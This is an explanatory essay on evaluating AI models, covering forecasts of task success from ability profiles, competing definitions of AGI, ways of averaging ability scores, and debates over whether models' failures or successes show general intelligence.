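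The best models of November 2026 made few mistakes on the written questions in Humanity's First Exam, so models now rarely err on a much wider range of short questions of that kind than they did in 2024. On whole jobs, however, the time a freelancer needed still did not predict whether a model would succeed.

Models can also misjudge their own chances of success. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to estimate their chance of completing a computing task before they started. On one set of 100 tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success by 13 percentage points on average, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On one task in a harder set, both models estimated an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

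### Predicting success from a profile of abilities

A statistical method might be a better guide than intuition. Zhou and colleagues developed one in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) that describes questions and models in the same terms. They wrote 18 scales for abilities and kinds of knowledge, with a description of each level, and a language model rates how much of each ability or kind of knowledge a question demands. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of these scales, and GPT-4o rates every question from 0 to 5 on abilities such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and identifying relevant information.

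The researchers then run a model on many rated questions. On each scale, its ability is roughly the level of demand at which it gets half the questions right. To predict the result on a new question, they rate the question and give the ratings to a program trained on the model's earlier successes and failures.

A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose that the chance of success is a product over the relevant scales,

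$$P = \prod_i \frac{1}{1+e^{-2(a_i-d_i)}},$$

where $a_i$ is the model's ability on scale $i$ and $d_i$ is what the task demands. With invented numbers, the prediction for two jobs would be:

| Scale | Model's ability | Choosing a restaurant | Drawing a floor plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying relevant information | 4.0 | 3 | 2 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 4.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Spatial reasoning | 2.5 | 1 | 4 |
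| Predicted chance of success | | 83% | 4% |

The model is good enough at two of the three abilities for either job, but its spatial reasoning is too weak for the floor plan. A failed probe could therefore inform a decision about work. For example, failures on spatial puzzles would lower the estimate for spatial reasoning, which would lower the forecast for floor plans but barely change the one for restaurants.

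Microsoft Research, which took part in the work, put the method's accuracy at about 88% for GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. That figure means little without each model's own score, because if a model gets 80% of the questions right, a forecaster who always predicts success is right 80% of the time. The method also had predictive power for kinds of task and whole benchmarks that it had not learned from, which is a more useful result because a forecaster can't rely on having seen similar questions there.

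It might not work as well for jobs, for two reasons. First, a single ability level describes a model properly only if the model succeeds less often as the demand rises. If a model proves theorems but miscounts mugs, a scale that rates counting mugs as easy will wrongly predict that the model can do it. Second, models failed the restaurant task mostly because they left out file names, and none of the 16 scales in *Scales++* directly measures whether an answer includes everything the user asked for. Benchmarks with one short correct answer seldom test this, so their results would have been little help in predicting the failure.

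### Testing whether a probe forecasts a failure at work

None of these studies checked whether a failure found by a probe predicted a particular failure in a job. The available scores allow only a rough comparison of three models. Claude Fable 5.2 did worse than GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon on the strict measure of Humanity's First Exam, but better on ShellBench, with 61.9% against their 58.8% and 58.7%. This reversal is not surprising, since most of the exam's errors came from pictures and most of ShellBench's files are text.

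A proper test would pair exam questions with a job that requires the same skill. Misjudged positions were the most common error on the exam, and floor plans require correct positions, so a researcher could predict that models with more of these errors will deliver worse floor plans. The comparison has to control for general ability, because better models tend to do better at everything. Suppose two models both complete 40% of writing projects, but one gets 90% of the position questions right and the other 50%. If the position questions measure a skill that floor plans require, the second model should complete far fewer floor plans. If both complete the same number, the failure doesn't matter for that job, perhaps because the weaker model reads the measurements from the client's file and never has to judge them by eye.

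The study would also need many models. With five, the correlation between probe scores and job scores must reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but with 18 it must reach only 0.47. Developers could also test for a causal link by training a model until it passes the position questions and then giving it the floor-plan task again. If its plans don't improve, something else is causing the bad plans.

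## What failures show about general intelligence

A company can judge whether a failure matters by looking at the work it needs done. Whether the same failure counts against general intelligence depends on the definition, and current definitions lead to different conclusions about the same model.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used several definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to test the claim that current models are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based only on task performance, but failed under those based on psychological tests of ability or on how efficiently a system learns. The result under economic definitions was undetermined without evidence that models were replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone. The evidence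 was from 2024 and 2025, so some verdicts may have changed since, but the definitions would still disagree because they measure different things.

### Three definitions

In 2019, François Chollet defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it learns skills across a range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far the new tasks differ from the old. These factors matter because, according to ARC Prize, developers with unlimited training data can give a system a high level of skill even if it generalises poorly. If one player becomes good at a card game after ten rounds and another reaches the same level after ten million, the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

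*ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Under this definition, a missing skill does not by itself disqualify a model. A model that miscounts mugs could still qualify if it learned to count them from as few corrections as a person would need.

ARC Prize uses its benchmarks to measure the remaining gap between models and people. The ARC-AGI-3 score counts only moves, not what the model read in training, although Chollet's definition of intelligence takes prior experience into account. The near-perfect scores of late 2026, from models whose harness preserved their reasoning, therefore show that these models need about as few moves as people, but not that they learn as efficiently by Chollet's definition.

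Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, start from human abilities instead. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of test results by working out which tests the same people tend to do well on. Each of ten broad abilities contributes up to 10 points:

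| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

A typical test of memory storage asks the model to summarise the ending of a draft that the user showed it the day before. Both models scored zero on all such tests. GPT-5 also scored zero on adaptation, the ability to infer an unstated rule from feedback on guesses, which is a small part of the reasoning score. That result is probably out of date, since the best models now work out the rules of ARC-AGI-3's games in a similar way.

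A total score of 100% is a higher standard than the definition suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues say it represents someone who has mastered all the tested abilities, not just anyone with a college degree.

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) that earlier proposals lack good comparisons with people. They list ten faculties: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving and social cognition. They propose testing each faculty by giving the same unpublished tasks to the system and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The result would be a profile showing what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty, with no overall score.

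The proposal by Burnell and colleagues is still a plan. Its profiles are hypothetical, and good tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition are still scarce. Its ten faculties also differ from the ten abilities listed by Hendrycks and colleagues in ways that would change a verdict. Hendrycks and colleagues make speed a tenth of the total score, while Burnell and colleagues measure it separately from the faculties. Only Burnell and colleagues list metacognition as a separate faculty.

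### Can strengths make up for gaps?

Hendrycks and colleagues add up their ten scores, so a strong ability can make up for a weak one. Suppose a model scores 0.9 on nine abilities and 0.01 on the tenth. Its arithmetic mean is

$$\frac{9 \times 0.9 + 0.01}{10} \approx 0.81.$$

A model that scored 0.81 on everything would get the same result. The geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the tenth root, separates the two:

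$$(0.9^9 \times 0.01)^{1/10} \approx 0.57.$$

If the tenth score is zero, the product is zero and so is the geometric mean, however good the other nine are. Both means belong to a family with one adjustable number, $p$:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

Here $s_i$ is the score on ability $i$. Setting $p=1$ gives the arithmetic mean, letting $p$ approach 0 gives the geometric mean, and $p=-1$ gives the harmonic mean, which penalises weak scores more heavily still. As $p$ falls further, the result approaches the lowest score. With nine abilities at 0.9, the three means depend on the tenth as follows:

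| Tenth ability | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| 0.0001 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.001 |
| 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that a system with no long-term memory is not general, however high its average score. His measure averages $M_p$ over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1, so a model needs balanced abilities to score well. GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%, compared with arithmetic means of 27% and 58%. His mean for GPT-5 is one point higher than the total in the table.

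GPT-5's arithmetic mean is 58%, but its coherence score under Fourati's formula is 24%, mostly because it scores zero on memory storage. Fourati also considers a hypothetical successor that scores 30% on memory storage and the same as GPT-5 on everything else. Its arithmetic mean would be only 3 points higher, but its coherence score would be about 55%.

The value that replaces that zero is also arbitrary. Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16% instead of 0. Replacing them with 1% would give about 39%. No ordinary test could show which value is right, because a model that fails 100 questions in a row could still have a success rate of up to 3%.

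The result also depends on how finely researchers divide the abilities. Fourati applied the geometric mean to the parts of each ability and found that GPT-5's reasoning score fell from 70% to 19%, because the model scored zero on adaptation. He takes this as a sign that the published scores are inflated. But if researchers split abilities finely enough, most people will have a zero somewhere too. Someone who cannot keep a beat would score zero on rhythm, which is a separate item on Hendrycks and colleagues' list.

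The appropriate mean depends on how tasks combine abilities. Suppose each score is the chance of completing the part of a task that needs that ability. If every task needs only one ability, and all ten come up equally often, the model with nine scores of 0.9 and one of 0.01 succeeds 81% of the time. If every task needs all ten, it succeeds 0.4% of the time, compared with 35% for a model that scores 0.9 throughout. Real work lies somewhere in between, so whether strong abilities can compensate for weak ones depends partly on which abilities each job uses, which researchers could record.

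Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree with Fourati. They compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest parts limit its power, and warn that a system could score 90% overall and still have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile of scores along with the total.

In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, David Duffy compares models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, who cannot recall recent conversations, and says that such deficits don't stop someone from being generally intelligent. A patient like that would struggle in most jobs, so a low test score can be a fair measure of usefulness but not of intelligence.

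### The argument from failure

In its simplest form, the argument from a failure to a conclusion about general intelligence has two premises:

1. General intelligence requires ability A.
2. The model lacks A.
3. Therefore, the model is not generally intelligent.

ARC Prize has made this argument about learning unfamiliar games. "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI," its team wrote when it previewed ARC-AGI-3, according to The Decoder. When ARC Prize published its results from human players, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

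#### Does general intelligence require the ability?

People can lack many abilities and still be generally intelligent. A blind person can't count the mugs in a photograph, and people with normal sight misjudge the lengths of lines in well-known illusions. If A is an ability that some plainly intelligent people lack, the first premise is false.

Researchers can easily set this standard too high by accident. Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the human median on even one of their ten faculties shows "significant cognitive weaknesses". But if people's scores followed bell curves and any two faculties had a correlation of 0.5, only one person in eleven would be above the median on all ten, and the rest would have significant weaknesses by the same measure. They also say that a system that lags behind people on any faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence. For that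 to be true, lagging has to mean something much worse than scoring below the median, such as scoring lower than nearly everyone.

The first premise is most convincing when A is part of the definition of AGI. On Chollet's definition, a system that needs thousands of examples where a person needs three is not an AGI, whatever its other strengths. Since an AGI must be able to acquire *any* human skill, one failure to learn as people do is enough to refute a claim of AGI, but success on any finite set of games can't prove it.

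#### Does the model lack the ability?

The second premise requires a limit, but many reported failures show something weaker than a limit. The best models on Humanity's First Exam solved every family of questions at least once, so their errors are evidence of unreliability. Unreliability could still support the argument if A is *reliable* counting, but then the first premise would have to be that general intelligence requires reliability, which is more controversial.

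Doubts about the two premises also compound. If someone is 80% sure that A is necessary and 71% sure that the model lacks it, and the two judgements are independent, the argument justifies only 57% confidence in its conclusion. Any further confidence would have to come from other evidence.

#### Whose ability is it when the model uses a tool?

Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools. Companies often don't disclose how their systems work, and a model tested without its tools would behave differently from the product people use. They admit that this awkwardly makes a model's intelligence depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also defeat the purpose of a test. If a system searches the internet during a history test, the result measures its ability to search rather than its memory. At the least,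 they say, people taking the same test should have the same tools.

Hendrycks and colleagues are more suspicious of such aids. They describe "capability contortions", in which a system's strength in one area hides a weakness in another. For example, a model that cannot store new memories may reread a very long record of earlier work, and one that recalls facts unreliably may look them up.

This choice matters a great deal for long-term memory. A harness that saves notes and puts them back into the prompt could pass the test about yesterday's draft. Burnell and colleagues deliberately ignore the mechanism and measure only how well a system keeps track of information over time, so they could count the notes as memory. Hendrycks and colleagues would object that rereading takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. This objection could be tested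 by having a note-taking system work on one project for a month. If it used what it had learned as well as a human colleague did, it would have the ability in every sense that matters to the project, and only the mechanism would still be in dispute.

### The argument from easy failures

Another argument is based on the contrast between what a model can and cannot do, and doesn't assume that any particular ability is essential. A person who understands enough to do a hard task can also do related tasks that are easier. So if a model does the hard task but fails at the easier ones, its success must rest on something other than understanding.

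*Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* is an example of this reasoning. In one of its cases, a coaching prompt told the model to ask exactly one question at a time and keep each reply to one paragraph. A Claude model and OpenAI's GPT models up to GPT-4o repeatedly broke both rules, although a child could follow them.

A person's skill at one task usually predicts their skill at similar tasks. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that this isn't true of language models. They can solve advanced mathematics problems but fail elementary ones, or answer a question correctly in one wording but not in another. They also can't tell when they should be unsure. She concludes that any internal models of the world they have are unlike ours.

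This also affects how we interpret their successes. A bar exam is a reasonable guide to a human lawyer's ability because we can assume the candidate has not memorised thousands of books, but we can't assume this of a language model. A system can also be right for the wrong reason. Mitchell recalls a 2018 report on a neural network that classified photographs of skin lesions very accurately, partly because malignant lesions were more often photographed next to a ruler.

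Some of her evidence is weaker than it looks. The skin classifier was not a language model. The problem about Oliver's kiwis, which she also cites, comes from a study of models from 2024, and some of the other added clauses in that study were ambiguous. But these weaknesses don't undermine her conclusion, which is only that models can represent the world differently from people without failing to represent it at all.

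#### A small model that solves the 15 puzzle

Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, built a model simple enough to show where a jagged profile can come from. The 15 puzzle has 15 numbered tiles and one empty square on a four-by-four grid, and the player slides tiles into the empty square until they are in order. A teacher program solved a million random boards. Bhatia wrote each game as a line of tokens: 16 for the starting board, one for each tile moved, and a full stop when the puzzle was solved. Bhatia then trained a small transformer only on these lines to predict the next token.

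The model failed on two of 3,000 new boards, and on 2,996 it played exactly the moves the teacher would have played. It couldn't have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards.

Bhatia then gave the model a board that was one move from being solved. The model made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that could not move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to write the full stop. Bhatia always took the most probable token, so random sampling did not cause these failures, and the model gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

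Bhatia's explanation is that random starting boards are almost never easy. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million training games have roughly a 72% chance of including no such start. The model did meet nearly solved positions in training, because every game passes through one just before it ends. But those positions were only implied by the moves so far, while in Bhatia's test the position was written out at the start. A pianist who has learned a piece by rote may likewise be unable to begin at the last bar.

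The model's success here clearly rests on something narrower than a grasp of the rules. Frontier models may not fail for the same reason, since they learn from far more varied data. If the explanation is right, adding easy starting boards to the training data should remove the failure, so it may not be a limit of transformers even in this small case.

#### Different minds, different easy tasks

Tasks that are easy for people are easy partly because of how people develop. A child has spent years looking at and handling objects before anyone asks how many mugs are on a table. A language model is trained very differently, so we should expect different tasks to be easy for it, even if it understands a great deal.

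The same argument could be made against people, who also fail at some tasks that models find easy. GPT-5.5 can correctly write out the product of two nine-digit numbers, which most mathematicians could not do in their heads. Nobody would conclude that mathematicians don't understand numbers, because mental multiplication has little to do with what they understand.

This reply works well when the easy and hard tasks need different abilities. Proving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't require counting mugs in a picture, so failure at one is weak evidence about how a model does the other. The reply works badly for the 15 puzzle, where the easy task is the last step of the hard one. A system that applied the rules of the puzzle to whatever board it received would solve the easy board too.

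Failure on an easy task is the strongest evidence that a model lacks understanding when the model has solved a harder task that contains the easy one. Testers could look for such pairs. If a model proves a theorem about all triangles but applies it wrongly to one particular triangle, its proof probably doesn't come from the kind of understanding a mathematician has. Testers would first have to rule out a slip or a badly worded question.

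### Do claimed limits last?

Predictions based on models' current failures have often been wrong. GPT-4 failed all of Arkoudas's problems, and models of its time could not plan reliably or multiply four-digit numbers. Later models plan about as well as classical planners and multiply 20-digit numbers when they can write out the steps.

Research mathematics changed even faster. In early 2026, a group of mathematicians released First Proof, ten previously unpublished questions from their own research. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) reports that the best public models got nearly all of them wrong, usually in long and polished proofs. By the end of November, Alpöge and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

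Some of the weaknesses behind the earlier failures may remain despite that success. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee examined eight proofs by a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found that all eight relied on a claim the model had not justified. In one, the model called the claim that made its answer wrong a "fundamental result". Lean rejects any step without a justification, so the Riemann proof could not contain this kind of gap. A model that can find correct proofs with such a checker may still write faulty ones without it.

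#### Progress on the test or on the ability

ARC-AGI-1, the first of Chollet's benchmarks, tests whether a solver can infer the rule behind a few pairs of coloured grids. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private tasks, and the best competition score in 2024 was 53.5%. By March 2026 the best AI result was 90.5%, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026).

Part of that rise may come from practice on similar puzzles. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3, the prompt didn't mention ARC-AGI or say which number stood for which colour, yet the model used the benchmark's colour code in its reasoning. *ARC-AGI-3* infers that the training data contained plenty of ARC material. It adds that developers can have a model generate millions of similar tasks, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results. Benchmark scores can then rise without an equal gain in the ability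 to learn something new.

Some limits may last even if models have a good record of overcoming them. Suppose there are ten claimed limits today, and each has an 80% chance of disappearing within three years. If they are independent, the chance that all ten disappear is about 11%. One can therefore reasonably doubt each claim and still expect at least one to hold. The importance of a single lasting limit depends again on the definition of AGI, since it would barely lower an arithmetic mean but could rule out AGI under Chollet's definition.

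The cause of a failure is probably a better guide to how long it will last than the general record. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, seven of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten scores rose and three, including long-term memory storage, stayed the same. Companies normally freeze a model's parameters before releasing it, so more training of the same kind is unlikely to help a model remember yesterday's conversation. A weakness like this should last until someone changes the design or adds memory through the harness.

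*ARC-AGI-3* proposes another lasting weakness, which is that reasoning models, unlike humans, do well only where their training covers the subject and answers can be checked exactly. The Riemann proof fits this account, because mathematics meets both conditions. Freelance design fits less well. There is no exact way to check whether a floor plan or animation is good, yet the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year.

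#### Tests built where models still fail

New benchmarks tend to start with low scores because their designers look for tasks that models cannot do. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says that every version of ARC is meant to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". A score below 1% at launch is therefore partly a result of how the tasks were chosen. Someone who looked only at the newest benchmark each year would see scores near zero every time, even though models solve nearly every problem in the old ones.

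The effort it takes to find a gap between people and models may be more informative. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that people need about 30 seconds for an average task in ARC-AGI-1 and about 300 seconds in ARC-AGI-2. Many of the games in ARC-AGI-3 take several minutes, and people completed only 42% of their attempts at the public ones. This is hard to reconcile with the statement in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* that people reach nearly 100% on all versions with minimal effort. If designers need longer and harder tasks to find a gap, it is probably narrowing, at least for puzzles of this kind. Designers don't yet seem to need such tasks for pictures, since counting mugs still reveals a gap and takes a person only a few seconds.

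### The case that current models already qualify

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that it does. They start from a common informal definition of a generally intelligent system, one that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but think we can still recognise clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which do not. They argue that we should judge models as we judge other people, by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. By that standard, they say, current models have already given more evidence of general intelligence than we ask of any individual person.

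Because this definition includes the word "almost", one missing ability can't refute it. A critic would have to show that models fail at a substantial share of what people do. Chen and colleagues answer several such criticisms. They reply that people have false memories, much as models invent facts, and that we would call an oracle intelligent if it answered every question correctly, even though it, like the models, set no goals of its own.

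Daily Nous collected responses from philosophers, who found several weaknesses in the comment. Daniel Story points out that it defines general intelligence by human tasks but dismisses the demand for a body as biased towards humans, although moving about is a human task too. Will Conner thinks the comment relies too quickly on the oracle to answer the view that general intelligence requires forming new goals in new situations. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the comment slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI", and doubts that the question is a good one.

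In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that the comment changes what AGI has historically meant. They say the term stood for flexible and reliable competence in new situations, which high benchmark scores don't establish. They cite a study in which people and models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgement while models gave confident answers. Scoring only the ratings would not have revealed this difference.

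They also discount the mathematical proofs that models had produced by then as fast search and recombination of known techniques. The Riemann proof makes this view harder to maintain. One could describe that proof the same way, but human mathematicians also recombine known techniques. For the objection to count against models, critics would have to identify a kind of problem that recombination cannot solve, and models would have to keep failing at it.

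The clearest disagreement is over learning. Some object that models need vastly more examples than children do. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a single year. The two are equally good at chess, but Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency of learning, so by his definition the player who needed one year is more intelligent, other things being equal. Neither the example nor a failed test can settle the dispute until the two sides agree on whether they are measuring skill or the speed of acquiring it.

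Tim Maudlin rejects the idea that behaviour is enough to show intelligence. He imagines an enormous table that lists a suitable reply to every possible typed message. It would pass any test conducted by keyboard, but only the people who wrote it would be intelligent. Maudlin accepts that such a table might not fit in the visible universe, but he thinks it still shows that how a system produces its answers matters. Knowing that other people have brains like ours helps justify inferring intelligence from their behaviour, but it doesn't justify the same inference for models.

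Bhatia's model shows that the problem can arise without an impossibly large table. The model had seen far too few boards to look up its answers, yet it hadn't learned to recognise a finished puzzle. Bhatia discovered this from the model's behaviour, by testing it on a kind of board that random sampling almost never produces. Failures can therefore reveal something about how a system gets its right answers, even to people who, like Chen and colleagues, judge intelligence only by behaviour.
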